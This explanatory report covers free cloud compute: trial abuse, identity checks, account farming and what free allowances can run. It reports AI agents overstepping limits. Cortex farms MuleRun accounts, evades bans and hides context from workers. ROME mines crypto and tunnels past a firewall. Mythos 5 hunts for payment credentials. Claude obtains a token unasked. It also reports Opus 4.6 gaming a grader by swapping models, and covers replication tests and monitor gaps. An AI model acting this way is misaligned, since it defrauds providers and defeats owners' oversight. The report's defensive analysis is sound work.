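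People can also lose their accounts after submitting the documents an identity check requires. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, who paid for a subscription and lost the account immediately after submitting a Russian passport. Russian passport holders in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. Nobody has confirmed that nationality was the cause, and Anthropic's published rules do not list Russian citizenship as grounds for suspension.

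Strict checks on trial sign-ups can save a provider money but also drive away paying customers. Suppose 600 people start a trial, 100 of them abusers, and each trial costs the company $25, as it did at an AI company that Emily Sands of Stripe described. If 4% of all the trials lead to a subscription, the company spends $15,000 and gets 24 customers. If a strict check stops every abuser but also drives away a tenth of the honest users, the company spends $11,250 on 450 trials and gets about 22 customers. It saves $3,750 and loses 2.4 customers, so the check is worthwhile only if a customer brings in less than about $1,560 in profit.

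That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a company selling $20 subscriptions but not for one selling to large businesses. The result depends on the assumed tenth, so providers prefer to reserve strict checks for suspicious sign-ups. Castle suggests that companies may be able to tolerate someone opening two or three accounts by hand, since their prices probably already allow for it.

### The US proposal on customer identification

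A provider that checks customers strictly risks losing honest ones to a competitor that doesn't. A law could remove that disadvantage by requiring every provider to do the same checks. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would have to collect each customer's name, address, phone number, email address, IP addresses and payment details.

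The department was mainly concerned about foreign hackers who rent American machines anonymously, but the proposal explicitly covered free and trial services, so a hacker could not have avoided the check by staying on a free account. Companies would first have had to work out which customers were foreign, so Americans would probably have faced some extra questions too.

The proposal applied to services on which customers can run software they choose. That includes virtual machines and probably CI runners, but free chatbot accounts fit the definition much less well because the provider chooses the software. The rule might therefore have done more against mining than against the resale of model access, which had become more lucrative by 2026.

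The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed one, on cloud customers' identities, in January 2021, and Joe Biden signed the other, on AI, in 2023. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order and left his own in place. The department had not issued a final rule by then.

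## Have AI agents gathered free compute themselves, and what limits them?

AI agents have gathered free compute, but in the one large case on record a person told them to. In April 2026, MuleRun, a company that runs AI agents for its customers, found that one user had opened 2,256 accounts to collect the company's free credits. An agent running on those accounts maintained the system that opened them. The other cases are much smaller. In one, a Claude model needed an account that had run out of credit, so it used a free model it found online instead. None of these cases shows an agent farming accounts without being told to.

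### The MuleRun case

MuleRun gives each agent a sandbox, a closed-off machine where it can write and run code, and gives new accounts free credits. The case comes from a single article, MuleRun's *Respect to the Man Chasing AI Immortality*, and warrants some caution. The article's byline credits an AI agent sent by the company's "entirely fictional" security team, its tone is half admiring, and it cites no confirmation from the other companies it mentions.

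On 13 April, MuleRun noticed 885 new accounts from two related email domains. Of these, 202 had appeared within 80 minutes, or one every 24 seconds, which is somewhat slower than PURPLEURCHIN at its peak on GitHub. MuleRun then linked the accounts to earlier ones from 27 email domains. The user had opened seven accounts between August and December 2025, roughly 900 in the next three months, and about 1,350 in the first half of April. MuleRun had already blocked some of the domains that month, but each time the user had moved to another.

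The investigation led to a public GitHub project whose code included the address of a database with no password. The database contained login details for 887 MuleRun accounts, 47 access keys for various services, and the user's chats with his own software. MuleRun calls him M and describes him as a young man in the Philippines who works in education and says he has never learned to code.

M gave orders through a chat bot called Compass. An agent called Cortex ran in a MuleRun sandbox and edited the whole system's code. Every 20 minutes, a scheduled program picked accounts that still had credit and started up to 50 worker agents on them. Another program registered new accounts. GitHub's CI service ran these programs through 56 workflows, which are files that specify what to run and when.

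M paid nothing for any of this. Besides MuleRun's credits, he used free tiers at GitHub and the database company and a seven-day trial of an email service. Keeping the GitHub project public probably helped him avoid charges, because GitHub's standard runners are free for public projects. The chat bot alone ran almost continuously, and in a private project it would have used up a free account's 2,000 monthly minutes in about 33 hours. But MuleRun found him through the public project.

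### 219 restarts

Cortex regularly ran out of credit and lost the account it was running on. A GitHub job checked on it every three minutes. When the credit ran out, the job chose another account, started a new session there and passed on the instructions. The new session copied the code from GitHub, read the previous session's notes and continued the work. This had happened 219 times by the time MuleRun investigated.

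MuleRun calls these restarts "reincarnations" and describes the system as self-evolving. That is partly fair, since Cortex was changing the code that kept it running, and GitHub began using each change as soon as Cortex saved it. But the article describes changes only to the code and instructions around the AI model. The model itself learned nothing, and each session passed only a set of files to the next.

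MuleRun banned a large batch of accounts on the morning of 13 April. Within hours, Cortex had sped up the registration program and begun starting workers ten at a time instead of one by one. It also added a rule to stop sending out workers when the remaining credit fell below a certain level. MuleRun says M was asleep at the time.

### What M directed and what the agents did

| | M | The agents and programs |
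|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wrote a plan for a permanent assistant living on free services | Kept the system running between his orders |
| Accounts | Asked for new ones in chat and ordered useless ones removed | Scheduled programs registered them, and Cortex adjusted those programs |
| Workers' tasks | Defined them | Workers did some and refused about 70% |
| The April ban | Slept through the first response | Cortex rewrote parts of the system |
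| Secrecy | Listed 12 words the system must never use, including "farming" | Cortex gave some tasks more neutral names |

M chose the goal and wanted more accounts. His messages to Compass include "create 5 new accounts" and "QUICKER, FASTER, SPEED". Cortex chose many of the methods, some while nobody was watching. It acted more independently than a tool that M operated step by step, but it didn't go looking for compute by itself.

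Ordinary scheduled software filled in the sign-up forms, as it did for PURPLEURCHIN. The AI seems to have replaced the programmer. The group behind PURPLEURCHIN needed people who could build and repair such software, whereas M told MuleRun's agents what he wanted and they wrote it. MuleRun doubts that M is quite the beginner he claims to be, given how complicated the result was. If his claim is even roughly true, agents have mainly reduced the skill needed for account farming.

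### The workers that refused

M had defined 138 tasks for the workers. Some were harmless, such as writing daily summaries of AI news or notes on the speeches of Andrew Tate, an online influencer he admired. Others involved studying how AI platforms handle sign-ups and free allowances, or finding new sources of free compute.

About 70% of the workers refused. One task, on opening accounts in bulk, produced 15 answers, all of them refusals. The system filed the refusals as research findings and gave them a quality score of 75.

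At full capacity, 50 workers every 20 minutes would come to 3,600 sessions a day. With 70% refusing, about 2,500 sessions would have produced nothing, though a refusal presumably uses less credit than a finished task. The AI's own refusals therefore limited the operation, without anyone at MuleRun reviewing the requests.

They were also easy to weaken. Cortex removed the background about the wider system from the workers' instructions, so that a worker would see an ordinary research question. An agent can only refuse what it recognises, and most agents in this divided system saw very little. Cortex itself ran on the same platform, and MuleRun reports no case of it refusing to work on the registration software.

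### How it ended

MuleRun banned all 2,256 accounts. After it closed the last 21 with credit, the next restart of Cortex failed because no remaining account had the 200 credits a session needed. The GitHub jobs kept running on schedule but could no longer start a session.

MuleRun also reports that the system had by then shifted its effort to other AI platforms, which is hard to reconcile with a complete stop. The most likely explanation is that M still had access to those platforms but Cortex could run only on MuleRun. If so, he could have rebuilt the system elsewhere in a few days, but the article does not establish whether he did.

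He planned to move to a cloud machine with 24 gigabytes of memory, which one provider offers free with no time limit, and run an open-weight model there. MuleRun thinks this would have been legal and that it might never have discovered him. But the model he had chosen has 72 billion parameters, which take up 36 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, too much for the machine. He would have had to use a much smaller model, which would probably have made Cortex much less capable.

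### Do the numbers add up?

The article gives several account totals. M opened 2,256 accounts on MuleRun in total, including 885 in the April wave, and his database contains 887. The figure "900" seems to be a rounding of the two smaller numbers.

MuleRun counts 976 accounts, 47 keys and 25 services in total, but it lists only 11 services, with 916 accounts and 42 keys. The totals may include 14 smaller services missing from the list, which would account for the other 60 accounts and five keys. M put the commercial value of the whole collection at $5,000 to $10,000 a month, but the article does not show how he calculated this.

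This casts little doubt on the main story, because the timings and totals for the April wave agree. The claims about what Cortex did "autonomously" are weaker because they depend on MuleRun's reading of the code and chat logs, and an AI agent wrote up that reading.

### A free model in place of a paid one

Agents often work with limited credit, which can give them a reason to look for free alternatives. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a case from a METR study in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a task that required it to use GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. It had received the password to an account for this, but the account had run out of credit.

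Opus acknowledged in its reasoning that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, but noted that the scoring program tested only the output. It then searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that model.

The agent got a trivial amount of compute, but the case shows that a spending limit does not stop an agent from using free compute. The empty account was in effect a spending cap of zero, and the agent still got its inference. In the formula R = S/p + F, where S is money spent, p the unit price and F the free part, S stayed at zero while F went up, so anyone who looked only at the bill would have concluded that the agent had stopped.

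The substitution also spoiled the work, because a person who asks for GPT-3.5's answers presumably needs that specific model, perhaps for a comparison. An owner may be happy for an agent to save a few cents by using a free service, but would object to finding out months later that the results came from a different model.

### Data behind a token or a fee

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar behaviour involving data. Among four kinds of unintended behaviour, it lists cases in which Claude got past a restriction on data that normally required an access token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and it did not name the organisations involved.

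One of them became public two weeks later. Curi and Isenstadt (2026) report in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* that Claude was collecting public data for an internal statistics project when it found a dashboard of vote counts from the state of Georgia, which were normally available for a fee. According to an Anthropic spokesperson, the model requested a token to query the dashboard "without being asked to". It did not reach the voter registration system or change any records.

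Georgia's secretary of state's office later disputed part of this, saying the information was available on its free public Data Hub, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). If that is right, Claude saved nobody any money, but it still obtained access that no one had told it to obtain. A spending limit would not have detected that access, whether or not the data was free.

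This case involved vote counts rather than compute, and requesting one token is a much smaller step than opening 2,000 accounts. The similarity is that Claude, when it met a fee, continued the task by a route that happened to be free. A person would usually stop to ask whether their employer would pay.

### The phone number that Claude couldn't get

The best evidence on how an agent handles sign-up checks comes from a hacking exercise described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 was meant to attack a fictional company in a sealed environment, but a configuration mistake left the environment connected to the real internet.

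Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install packages. It needed an email address to create a PyPI account, but the email service it tried required a phone number. It looked for a free phone number, then tried to get money to pay for one, and failed at both. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and registered with that address. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

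In a September follow-up, Anthropic added that the attempts to find money had involved credentials for online payment processors and a search for cryptocurrency. It also partly retracted its July explanation, which had attributed the behaviour mostly to the model's belief that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the model was reckless. When researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

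Nobody had told Mythos 5 to open accounts, but it had been told to break into a system, and its developers had switched off the product's normal safeguards. An agent booking flights is unlikely to behave like this. A phone check stopped Mythos 5 at one service, partly because a phone number costs money, which the agent didn't have. An email check at the next service failed because free addresses are easy to get.

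### ROME mined on its developer's own machines

The most widely reported case of an AI agent mining cryptocurrency involves ROME, an experimental agent built by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, and described in their paper dated 31 December 2025. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME took graphics processors set aside for its own training and used them to mine, so the case does not involve free compute.

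It also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer that could bypass the firewall. The researchers wrote that these events "were not triggered by prompts requesting tunneling or mining", according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. They attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards an agent for results and so can reward odd ways of getting them. It is unclear why ROME turned to mining in particular. Neither outlet reports how much it mined or whether anyone received the coins.

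Unlike M's system, ROME opened no accounts and used compute that its developers were already paying for. But no person had asked for the mining, so ROME is better evidence than MuleRun that an agent may divert compute unprompted.

A spending limit would have missed it, and a cap on total machine hours might have too, because the processors were already assigned to ROME's training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations and traffic that looked like mining. In response, the researchers tightened ROME's restrictions and changed its training.

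### What replication tests have measured

Researchers have studied some of the same skills to find out whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet and keep running without human control, which would require it to obtain compute. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations that cover obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining money or compute, copying the model onto new machines, and staying there.

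In one test, the agent signs up for an AWS account, including simulated checks by email and text message. Another test imitates the identity checks that banks use, and the agent has to produce a selfie and a matching photo of an invented ID. AISI ran all the tests in a sandbox and simulated outside services where it could.

The seven models AISI tested were good at navigating cloud providers' websites and choosing machines of a suitable size, but they failed the identity check completely. Many tried to draw an ID card with simple graphics code, and the results would not have fooled anybody. AISI expected models to get better at this soon because better image generators had come out since the test.

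The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, but the scoring counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would reach 50%. Such a model would be useless for most jobs but might be good enough for opening free accounts, since the agent loses very little when a sign-up fails and can try again.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at the early stages, obtaining compute and money, than at copying themselves and keeping their access. AISI doesn't report the identity check separately in these later results, so they don't show whether its prediction came true. The models tested are now more than a year old, and current ones are much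 more capable.

AISI warns that its tasks are simpler than their real-world equivalents, and Mythos 5's difficulties suggest one reason. A simulated sign-up can test whether an agent copies a code from a text message into a form. Mythos 5 could almost certainly have done that, but it had no phone to receive the message. A test that supplies a phone number leaves out the hard part for an account farmer, which is obtaining one.

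Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), scores models on self-replication with five tasks built around command-line programs and computer processes. These tasks are relevant to what an agent could do once it had a machine, but hardly to whether it could open an account to get one.

### Accounts that agents can open with permission

Some companies are making it easier for agents to sign up. AWS is the clearest example, and a coding agent has already opened an account there for its user. M's system used another kind of service, holding 15 keys for companies that run web browsers for AI agents so that the agents can use websites designed for people.

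Agents are also getting more ways to pay. AISI sorted more than 1,000 finance-related tools published for AI agents between December 2024 and July 2025 by how much an agent could do without a person. A growing share of the new tools let agents make transactions themselves instead of only reading data, with the steepest rise in the last month of that period. AISI counted public listings and did not check that each tool worked as described.

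A payment tool would make some of the obstacles in these cases easier to overcome. With one, Mythos 5 could have bought a phone number. But the charge would have appeared on a spending record, where an owner might have noticed it and wondered what it was for.

Whether letting agents sign up leads to more farming depends on what the provider ties the account to. If an agent must open the account in a verified owner's name, the provider can give that owner one allowance, however many agents they run. If an email address is enough, agent sign-up just makes farming easier, because farmers no longer have to automate the provider's forms.

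### What an agent's operator can do

The person or company running an agent can limit its access to free compute in several ways, but M wanted as many accounts as he could get, so it was up to the providers to stop him. An owner who doesn't want an agent to collect accounts can stop it more easily than any provider can, because the owner can see everything the agent does, while each provider sees only the accounts on its own service.

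**Contact details.** An agent that can read an inbox can pass an email check, and one that can read text messages can pass a phone check. Many owners give an agent the first ability without thinking about it when they connect it to their email for other reasons. It is safer for a person to hold the phone numbers and the main email address, and to have verification codes sent where the agent cannot read them. This works well for phone checks, as the Mythos 5 case shows, but much less well for email checks, because an agent with open internet access can get its own address.

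**Websites.** The owner therefore also has to control which sites the agent can reach. A list of approved sites is much stronger than a list of blocked ones, since nobody can list every service with a free tier. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all live web access for its internal evaluations after its October findings. Few owners could do the same with an agent that books travel or researches suppliers. A compromise is to let the agent read widely but submit forms only on approved sites. This would stop most sign-ups, although a request for a token, as in the Georgia case, can look much like ordinary reading.

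Such limits also need testing. Claude sometimes got around limits in its page-fetching tool by using URL shorteners, which replace a long web address with a short one that redirects to it. A filter therefore has to check the page a link redirects to as well as the original address. In the hacking exercises, Anthropic and its testing partner both thought there was no internet connection, and neither had checked carefully enough. Trying to open a forbidden page from inside the agent's environment takes a minute and would have revealed the mistake.

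To add up an agent's free compute, its owner needs a list of the agent's accounts. The list should include each account's email address, its free allowance and the date the allowance ends. It is better not to rely on the agent to keep this list. Sign-up confirmations in the inbox and a log of the sites the agent has contacted will reveal missing accounts. A new account is also harder to use unnoticed if the agent can log in only with passwords from a store that the owner controls.

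**A cap on compute.** With such a list, an owner can charge free use against the agent's budget as if it had cost the normal price. In place of S ≤ B, where B is the budget, the rule becomes

S + pF ≤ B

Dividing by p gives S/p + F ≤ B/p. The left-hand side is R, the total compute, so the cap now includes free compute.

With an ordinary spending limit of $50, an agent using GitHub's runners at $0.006 a minute could get 10,333 minutes, including 2,000 free ones. Under this rule, the free minutes count as $12, which leaves $38 to charge to the card and brings the total to 8,333 minutes. An agent that used only free minutes from five accounts would still have to stop at 8,333, even though nothing was charged to the card. The price p should be the provider's official price, because otherwise an agent could stretch the budget by buying from a cheap relay.

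The rule covers only the use that the owner can see. The free model that Opus 4.6 found would have counted only if someone had logged which service the answers came from. The rule also doesn't address what the compute is used for, which was the problem with ROME.

Owners can tell an agent to stop and report back when its credit runs out, but an instruction alone is not enough. Opus 4.6 was told to use GPT-3.5 and went ahead with another model. If the scoring program had rejected any answer without a record from the right account, a free model's output would have earned no marks, and Opus 4.6 would have had no reason to make the substitution.

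Many companies use a second AI model to monitor what an agent does. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the hacking incidents. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A newer kind, which reviews the agent's reasoning afterwards, missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. For free compute, it is safer to watch for sign-ups, because a request to create an account looks the same whatever reason the agent gives. Most agents rarely need to create accounts, so a person can approve each request.

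## How much compute can be had without paying?

One honest person can collect about $1,000 of trial credit, once, and then keep a few small machines for as long as the offers last. A startup can get about $100,000 of credit. An account farm that opens 100 accounts a day might in theory get $24,000 a month, though a real one would probably get much less. Any of the three could run an AI agent on other companies' models. Only the startup could comfortably host a leading open-weight model, and none of them could train such a model.

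### What providers offer now

The table lists standard offers as of late 2026, except for Google's free model access, which dates from December 2025. The newer figures come mainly from Microsoft's *Azure free account terms & conditions*, Oracle's *OCI Cloud Free Tier FAQ* and GitLab's *Compute minutes*.

| Provider | Free allowance | Duration | Check at sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $100, plus up to $100 more | Six months | No card for most people; a $1 hold for some |
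| Google Cloud trial | $300 | 90 days | Card or other payment method |
| Google Cloud free tier | One very small machine, 2,500 build minutes a month, and other services | No end date | Same billing account |
| Azure | $200, plus some free services for a year | 30 days for the credit | Phone number and a card that isn't prepaid |
| Oracle trial | $300 | 30 days | Card; no virtual, single-use or prepaid cards |
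| Oracle free tier | Two Arm processor cores with 12 GB of memory, and two tiny machines | No end date | Same as the trial |
| GitHub CI | 2,000 minutes a month; no monthly limit for public projects | No end date | No card |
| GitLab CI | 400 minutes a month | No end date | Identity check for some users |
| Google Gemini | 20 requests a day on one Flash model | No end date, but "highly unstable" | Google account |

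The four cloud trials total $1,000 if a person earns all of AWS's extra credit, but half of that expires within 30 days. AWS gives two expiry periods for its credits, six months and 12 months. The difference matters only to someone who upgrades, because the free plan ends after six months.

An AI agent would face different sign-up checks at each provider. Oracle would turn down an agent that had only a virtual card. GitHub doesn't require a card, because it blocks an account without one when the account reaches its quota. GitLab is in between, since customers might need to verify their identity before they run jobs, and some do so with a card, according to its *Handling compute minutes and Storage*.

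Several of the standing offers used to be larger. In 2021, GitLab gave new public projects 50,000 minutes a month, but most now get the standard 400. Public copies of projects in GitLab's open-source programme can still run jobs for 50,000 minutes, because their jobs count at 1/125 of the normal rate.

On 15 June 2026, Oracle halved its free Arm machine from four cores and 24 GB of memory to two cores and 12 GB, without announcing it. InfoQ's *Oracle Quietly Halves Free Tier Ampere A1 Compute Limits* (2026) reports that some users found out when Oracle shut their machines down. Oracle's support staff told customers with pay-as-you-go accounts that they could keep the larger machine for free, but according to Oracle's documentation, the new limit applies to everyone.

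Users may also find no machine available even when they have allowance left. Oracle warns that its free machines sometimes run out in a region, and that more may not appear for several days.

Free GPU time comes mostly from hosted notebook services. Google Cloud's free tier and trial both exclude GPUs. Colab varies its limits with demand instead of publishing a fixed quota. Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, offered about 30 GPU-hours a week in 2025, and the estimates below use that figure.

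Free inference is the hardest kind to total because it comes in many small offers that change often. M, who ran the MuleRun account farm, had collected keys from several such services. MuleRun lists 13 for NVIDIA's model service, nine for OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hundreds of models, and one each for Gemini, Hugging Face and Groq, a company that runs open-weight models on its own chips. The number of keys is a poor guide to how many tokens he could get from them.

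### Three estimates

Comparing a trial credit with a month of free machine time requires prices. The estimates here use 4 cents for a processor-hour (one processor core working for an hour), $4 for an hour on a modern data-centre GPU, and $5 for a million tokens from a good AI model. These are round, illustrative numbers, and real prices vary several-fold, especially for tokens.

| | One honest person | One startup | A farm opening 100 accounts a day |
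|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $1,000 once | $100,000 once | $24,000 a month |
| Processor-hours | 25,000 once, and 1,760 a month | 2.5 million once | 600,000 a month |
| GPU-hours | 130 a month, on older GPUs | 25,000 once | 6,000 a month, if the trials covered GPUs |
| Tokens | 40 million once, and 6 million a month | 20 billion once | 4.8 billion a month |

The one-off amounts in each column are alternatives, since a startup that spends its $100,000 on GPUs has nothing left for tokens. The farm's monthly figures are also alternatives.

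An honest person can get 1,760 processor-hours a month after the trials run out, 1,500 of them from Oracle's free machine. Google Cloud's build service adds 83, two of its other services add 50 each, GitHub adds 67 and GitLab about 13. The total leaves out the tiny machines and GitHub's free minutes for public projects, which have no monthly limit. Renting the same amount of processing from a cloud company would probably cost a few tens of dollars a month, so the free compute is useful but not worth much.

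What each credit covers limits how many tokens the person can get. AWS credit can pay for Claude, so its $200 buys 40 million tokens. Trial users on Google Cloud can't use other companies' AI models until they upgrade, and Microsoft's $200 doesn't cover products sold under another company's brand. The estimate of 6 million tokens a month is based on an assumed 20 Gemini requests a day at 10,000 tokens each.

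**The startup.** AWS advertises startup credits of up to $100,000 on its general offers page and up to $200,000 on its application page. The estimate uses the lower figure, which would pay for eight modern GPUs for 130 days or 20 billion tokens for an agent. METR's investigators used about $400,000 in API credits for a single investigation, so a heavy user of AI agents could spend the whole grant in weeks.

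The $24,000 estimate for the farm assumes 100 accounts a day for 30 days, each yielding $8, which is roughly what Stripe's figures imply for a blocked trial at an AI company. It also assumes that every account stays open long enough to use its full allowance, and many don't.

### How much depends on an account's lifetime

A farm's daily yield is

C = r × L × q

where r is the number of accounts it opens per day, L is the number of days each one survives, and q is how much each account uses per day. The product r × L is the number of accounts alive at any time. A farm that opens 100 accounts a day and keeps each for four days has 400 of them, and if each uses $2 of computing a day, the farm gets $800 a day.

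The formula needs a correction when accounts run out before the provider closes them. If each account comes with a one-off credit of Q, it cannot yield more than Q however long it lasts, so

C = r × min(qL, Q)

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The next table applies this to two farms that each open 100 accounts a day. One collects $8 trial credits and uses $2 per account per day. The other collects GitHub's 2,000 monthly minutes and runs one machine nonstop on each account until the minutes are gone.

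| Each account survives | Trial credits, per day | GitHub machine-hours, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $8 | 100 |
| 6 hours | $50 | 600 |
| 1 day | $200 | 2,400 |
| 4 days | $800 | 3,333 |
| 30 days | $800 | 3,333 |
| 180 days | $800 | 20,000 |

At the top of the table, yield depends only on how long each account survives. A provider that closes accounts after an hour instead of a day cuts the farm's yield by 96%, even if it never blocks a sign-up. After four days the trial credits are used up, so an account that survives longer yields nothing more. The GitHub allowance renews every month, so an old account keeps providing compute. That makes a standing free tier riskier than trial credits for a provider that is slow to find farmed accounts, even when the monthly amount is small.

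The provider also has some control over q. If an agent can spend an account's whole $8 in ten minutes, closing the account after an hour saves nothing. Capping spending at $2 a day gives the provider four days to notice. Google Cloud and Microsoft both do something similar by not letting free users raise the limits on how much they can run at once.

An account farmer can't get around short lifetimes by saving allowances for later. Google Cloud and AWS don't roll over unused free minutes or monthly limits. Oracle may suspend an account that sits idle for 30 days, and Microsoft may remove an idle account's machines.

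### How much could PURPLEURCHIN have had?

The peak of the PURPLEURCHIN mining operation can be used to estimate a ceiling on free compute. Unit 42 reported that the operation was creating three to five GitHub accounts a minute in November 2022. At four a minute, that is 5,760 accounts a day.

The free quota at the time was almost certainly 2,000 minutes a month. Sysdig's estimate from October 2022 uses that figure, and so does a copy of GitHub's billing page from April 2024. If every account used its full quota, each day's new accounts would provide

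5,760 × 2,000 minutes = 11.52 million minutes = 192,000 hours

or 8,000 runners working all day. At GitHub's current price of $0.006 a minute, that much computing would cost about $69,000 a day.

An account didn't have to last long to use up its 2,000 minutes. Unit 42 found that the group's automatically written job files each contained 64 jobs. If GitHub had run all 64 together, they would have used up the minutes in just over half an hour. GitHub limits how many jobs an account can run at once, so it would have taken longer, but probably only a few hours.

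The group could have had more than 192,000 hours, because the quota doesn't apply to public projects, where an account could have kept running until GitHub closed it. If each account had run one machine nonstop for two days, the group would have had 276,000 hours a day.

The real yield was far lower, mainly because the group can't have kept up its peak rate. It created its 130,000 accounts over about 39 months, an average of about 110 a day across all services, or 2% of the GitHub peak. If the group opened all of its roughly 29,000 non-Heroku accounts on GitHub between September and November 2022 and used one full monthly quota on each, it would have had about 10,600 hours a day, equal to 440 runners running continuously instead of 8,000.

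Even 440 is probably too high for GitHub, which was closing accounts throughout. If a typical account used only 200 of its 2,000 minutes before GitHub suspended it, the number drops to 44. But Unit 42 saw only some of the GitHub accounts. A reasonable guess is that the group had between a few dozen and a few hundred GitHub runners working at once, plus whatever it got from Heroku.

Each job had to download and start its mining software before it could mine, so some jobs may never have done any useful work. This delay matters much more for a job that GitHub stops after ten minutes than for one that runs for a day.

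### The MuleRun owner's own estimate

M valued his accounts and keys at $5,000 to $10,000 a month, or about $5 to $10 for each of the 976 accounts that MuleRun counted. The $8 per trial in Stripe's figures falls within that range, which may be a coincidence but makes his number believable.

The estimate is less believable as a monthly income, because most of his accounts were new and a new account's sign-up credit can be spent only once. To keep getting $5,000 to $10,000 a month, he would have needed hundreds of new accounts every month. He opened 2,256 on MuleRun over about eight months, or roughly 280 a month. At $8 each, that is about $2,300 a month, though he was opening them much faster by the end.

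The $5,000 to $10,000 is presumably what a paying customer would have been charged. Because 70% of his workers refused their tasks, as little as $1,500 to $3,000 worth of that compute may have produced anything.

### Running an agent on free inference

Free compute suits AI agents because the agent program needs very little of it. The program sends text to a model, waits for the answer, and carries out the next step. A small free machine can do that all day. M's chat bot did it on GitHub's runners, where each run lasted 340 minutes and then started the next.

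The model is the expensive part of running an agent. An agent quickly uses up a free allowance counted in requests, because it sends a new request after nearly every step. At 20 requests a day, a 100-step task would take five days. A person chatting with the same model might never notice the limit.

Trial credit is more useful. The $200 from AWS buys 40 million tokens at the assumed price, enough for 400 tasks of 100,000 tokens each. Large tasks use it up much faster, and two requests like the $100 ones at Cursor would exhaust it.

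An agent can also combine offers. M planned to run his permanent assistant on Oracle's free machine, with Gemini's free tier as the main source of inference and Groq as the backup. An honest person could have had each part with one account at each company. M turned to farming accounts because he wanted dozens of workers at once.

A single person's free compute can keep one light agent running more or less indefinitely, and a farm's could support dozens of busy ones. Either way, the agents depend on companies that can see their requests, cut their quotas or close their accounts.

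### Hosting a small model

Someone who wants to avoid that dependence can run an open-weight model on a free machine. The first limit is memory, because the machine has to hold all of the model's parameters (also called weights). The amount needed is

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish models with 16 bits per parameter, and users often compress them to 4, which makes the answers slightly worse. By this formula, M's 72-billion-parameter model needs 36 GB at 4 bits. Oracle's free machine was too small for that even before its memory fell from 24 GB to 12 GB.

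If the operating system and the text being processed use 3 GB, the remaining 9 GB can hold a model with about 18 billion parameters, which is a useful size. InfoQ reports that people ran light AI inference on the larger version of this machine, and they can still run smaller models on the new one.

The second limit is speed. To produce each token, an ordinary model has to read all its parameters from memory. A rough upper bound is therefore

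tokens per second = memory speed in GB per second ÷ model size in GB

Suppose the free machine can read 20 GB a second. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it could produce about five tokens a second, roughly the speed of a fast reader. M's 72-billion-parameter model, if it had fitted, would have needed 1.8 seconds per token, or an hour for a 2,000-token answer.

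At five tokens a second, the small model could produce about 13 million tokens if it ran nonstop for a month. Buying that many tokens from a company that hosts a similar model would cost $1.30, assuming a price of 10 cents per million. Self-hosting on a free machine therefore saves little money, but the user has no quota to watch, and no AI company has a record of the requests.

### Hosting a leading open-weight model

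The leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB of memory. Many of these models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but the machine must still keep all of them in memory because the next token may use different ones.

Data-centre GPUs commonly have 80 GB of memory or more. Seven 80 GB cards could barely hold the model, so in practice an operator would rent a server with eight. At $4 per GPU-hour, the server costs $768 a day. A $100,000 startup grant would cover 130 days, assuming the provider lets a new customer rent that many GPUs. A $300 trial would cover just over nine hours, if it allowed GPUs.

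An account farm might instead try to split the model across many small machines. Holding 500 GB would take 42 of Oracle's 12 GB machines, with no memory left for anything else, and every token would have to pass through all 42 in order.

The links between machines would then be a problem, because the machines belong to different accounts, possibly in different regions, and have to communicate over the slow internet. If each handover took 20 milliseconds, a token would spend 0.84 seconds in transit, plus the time for the calculation itself. The GPUs in one server exchange data thousands of times faster. Sending several requests through the chain at once would raise the total output, but each user would still wait just as long.

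Account closures would cause even more trouble. If each of the 42 accounts survived for 30 days on average, which would be excellent for a farmed account, the provider would close one about every 17 hours. Each time, the whole model would stop until a replacement account had loaded its slice. If accounts lasted three days, the model would stop about every 1.7 hours. A miner that lost one of 42 machines would lose only about 2% of its output.

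Spare copies of each slice would help, but they need more accounts. Anyone able to keep hundreds of farmed accounts running would get better results from using free inference directly, where closing an account interrupts at most one request.

### Training a model

Training needs far more computing than running a model. A common rule of thumb is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where "operations" are single additions or multiplications, and "parameters" counts only those the model uses for each token. A small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. A modern GPU can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 a second in training, so the job takes about 83 GPU-hours and costs around $330.

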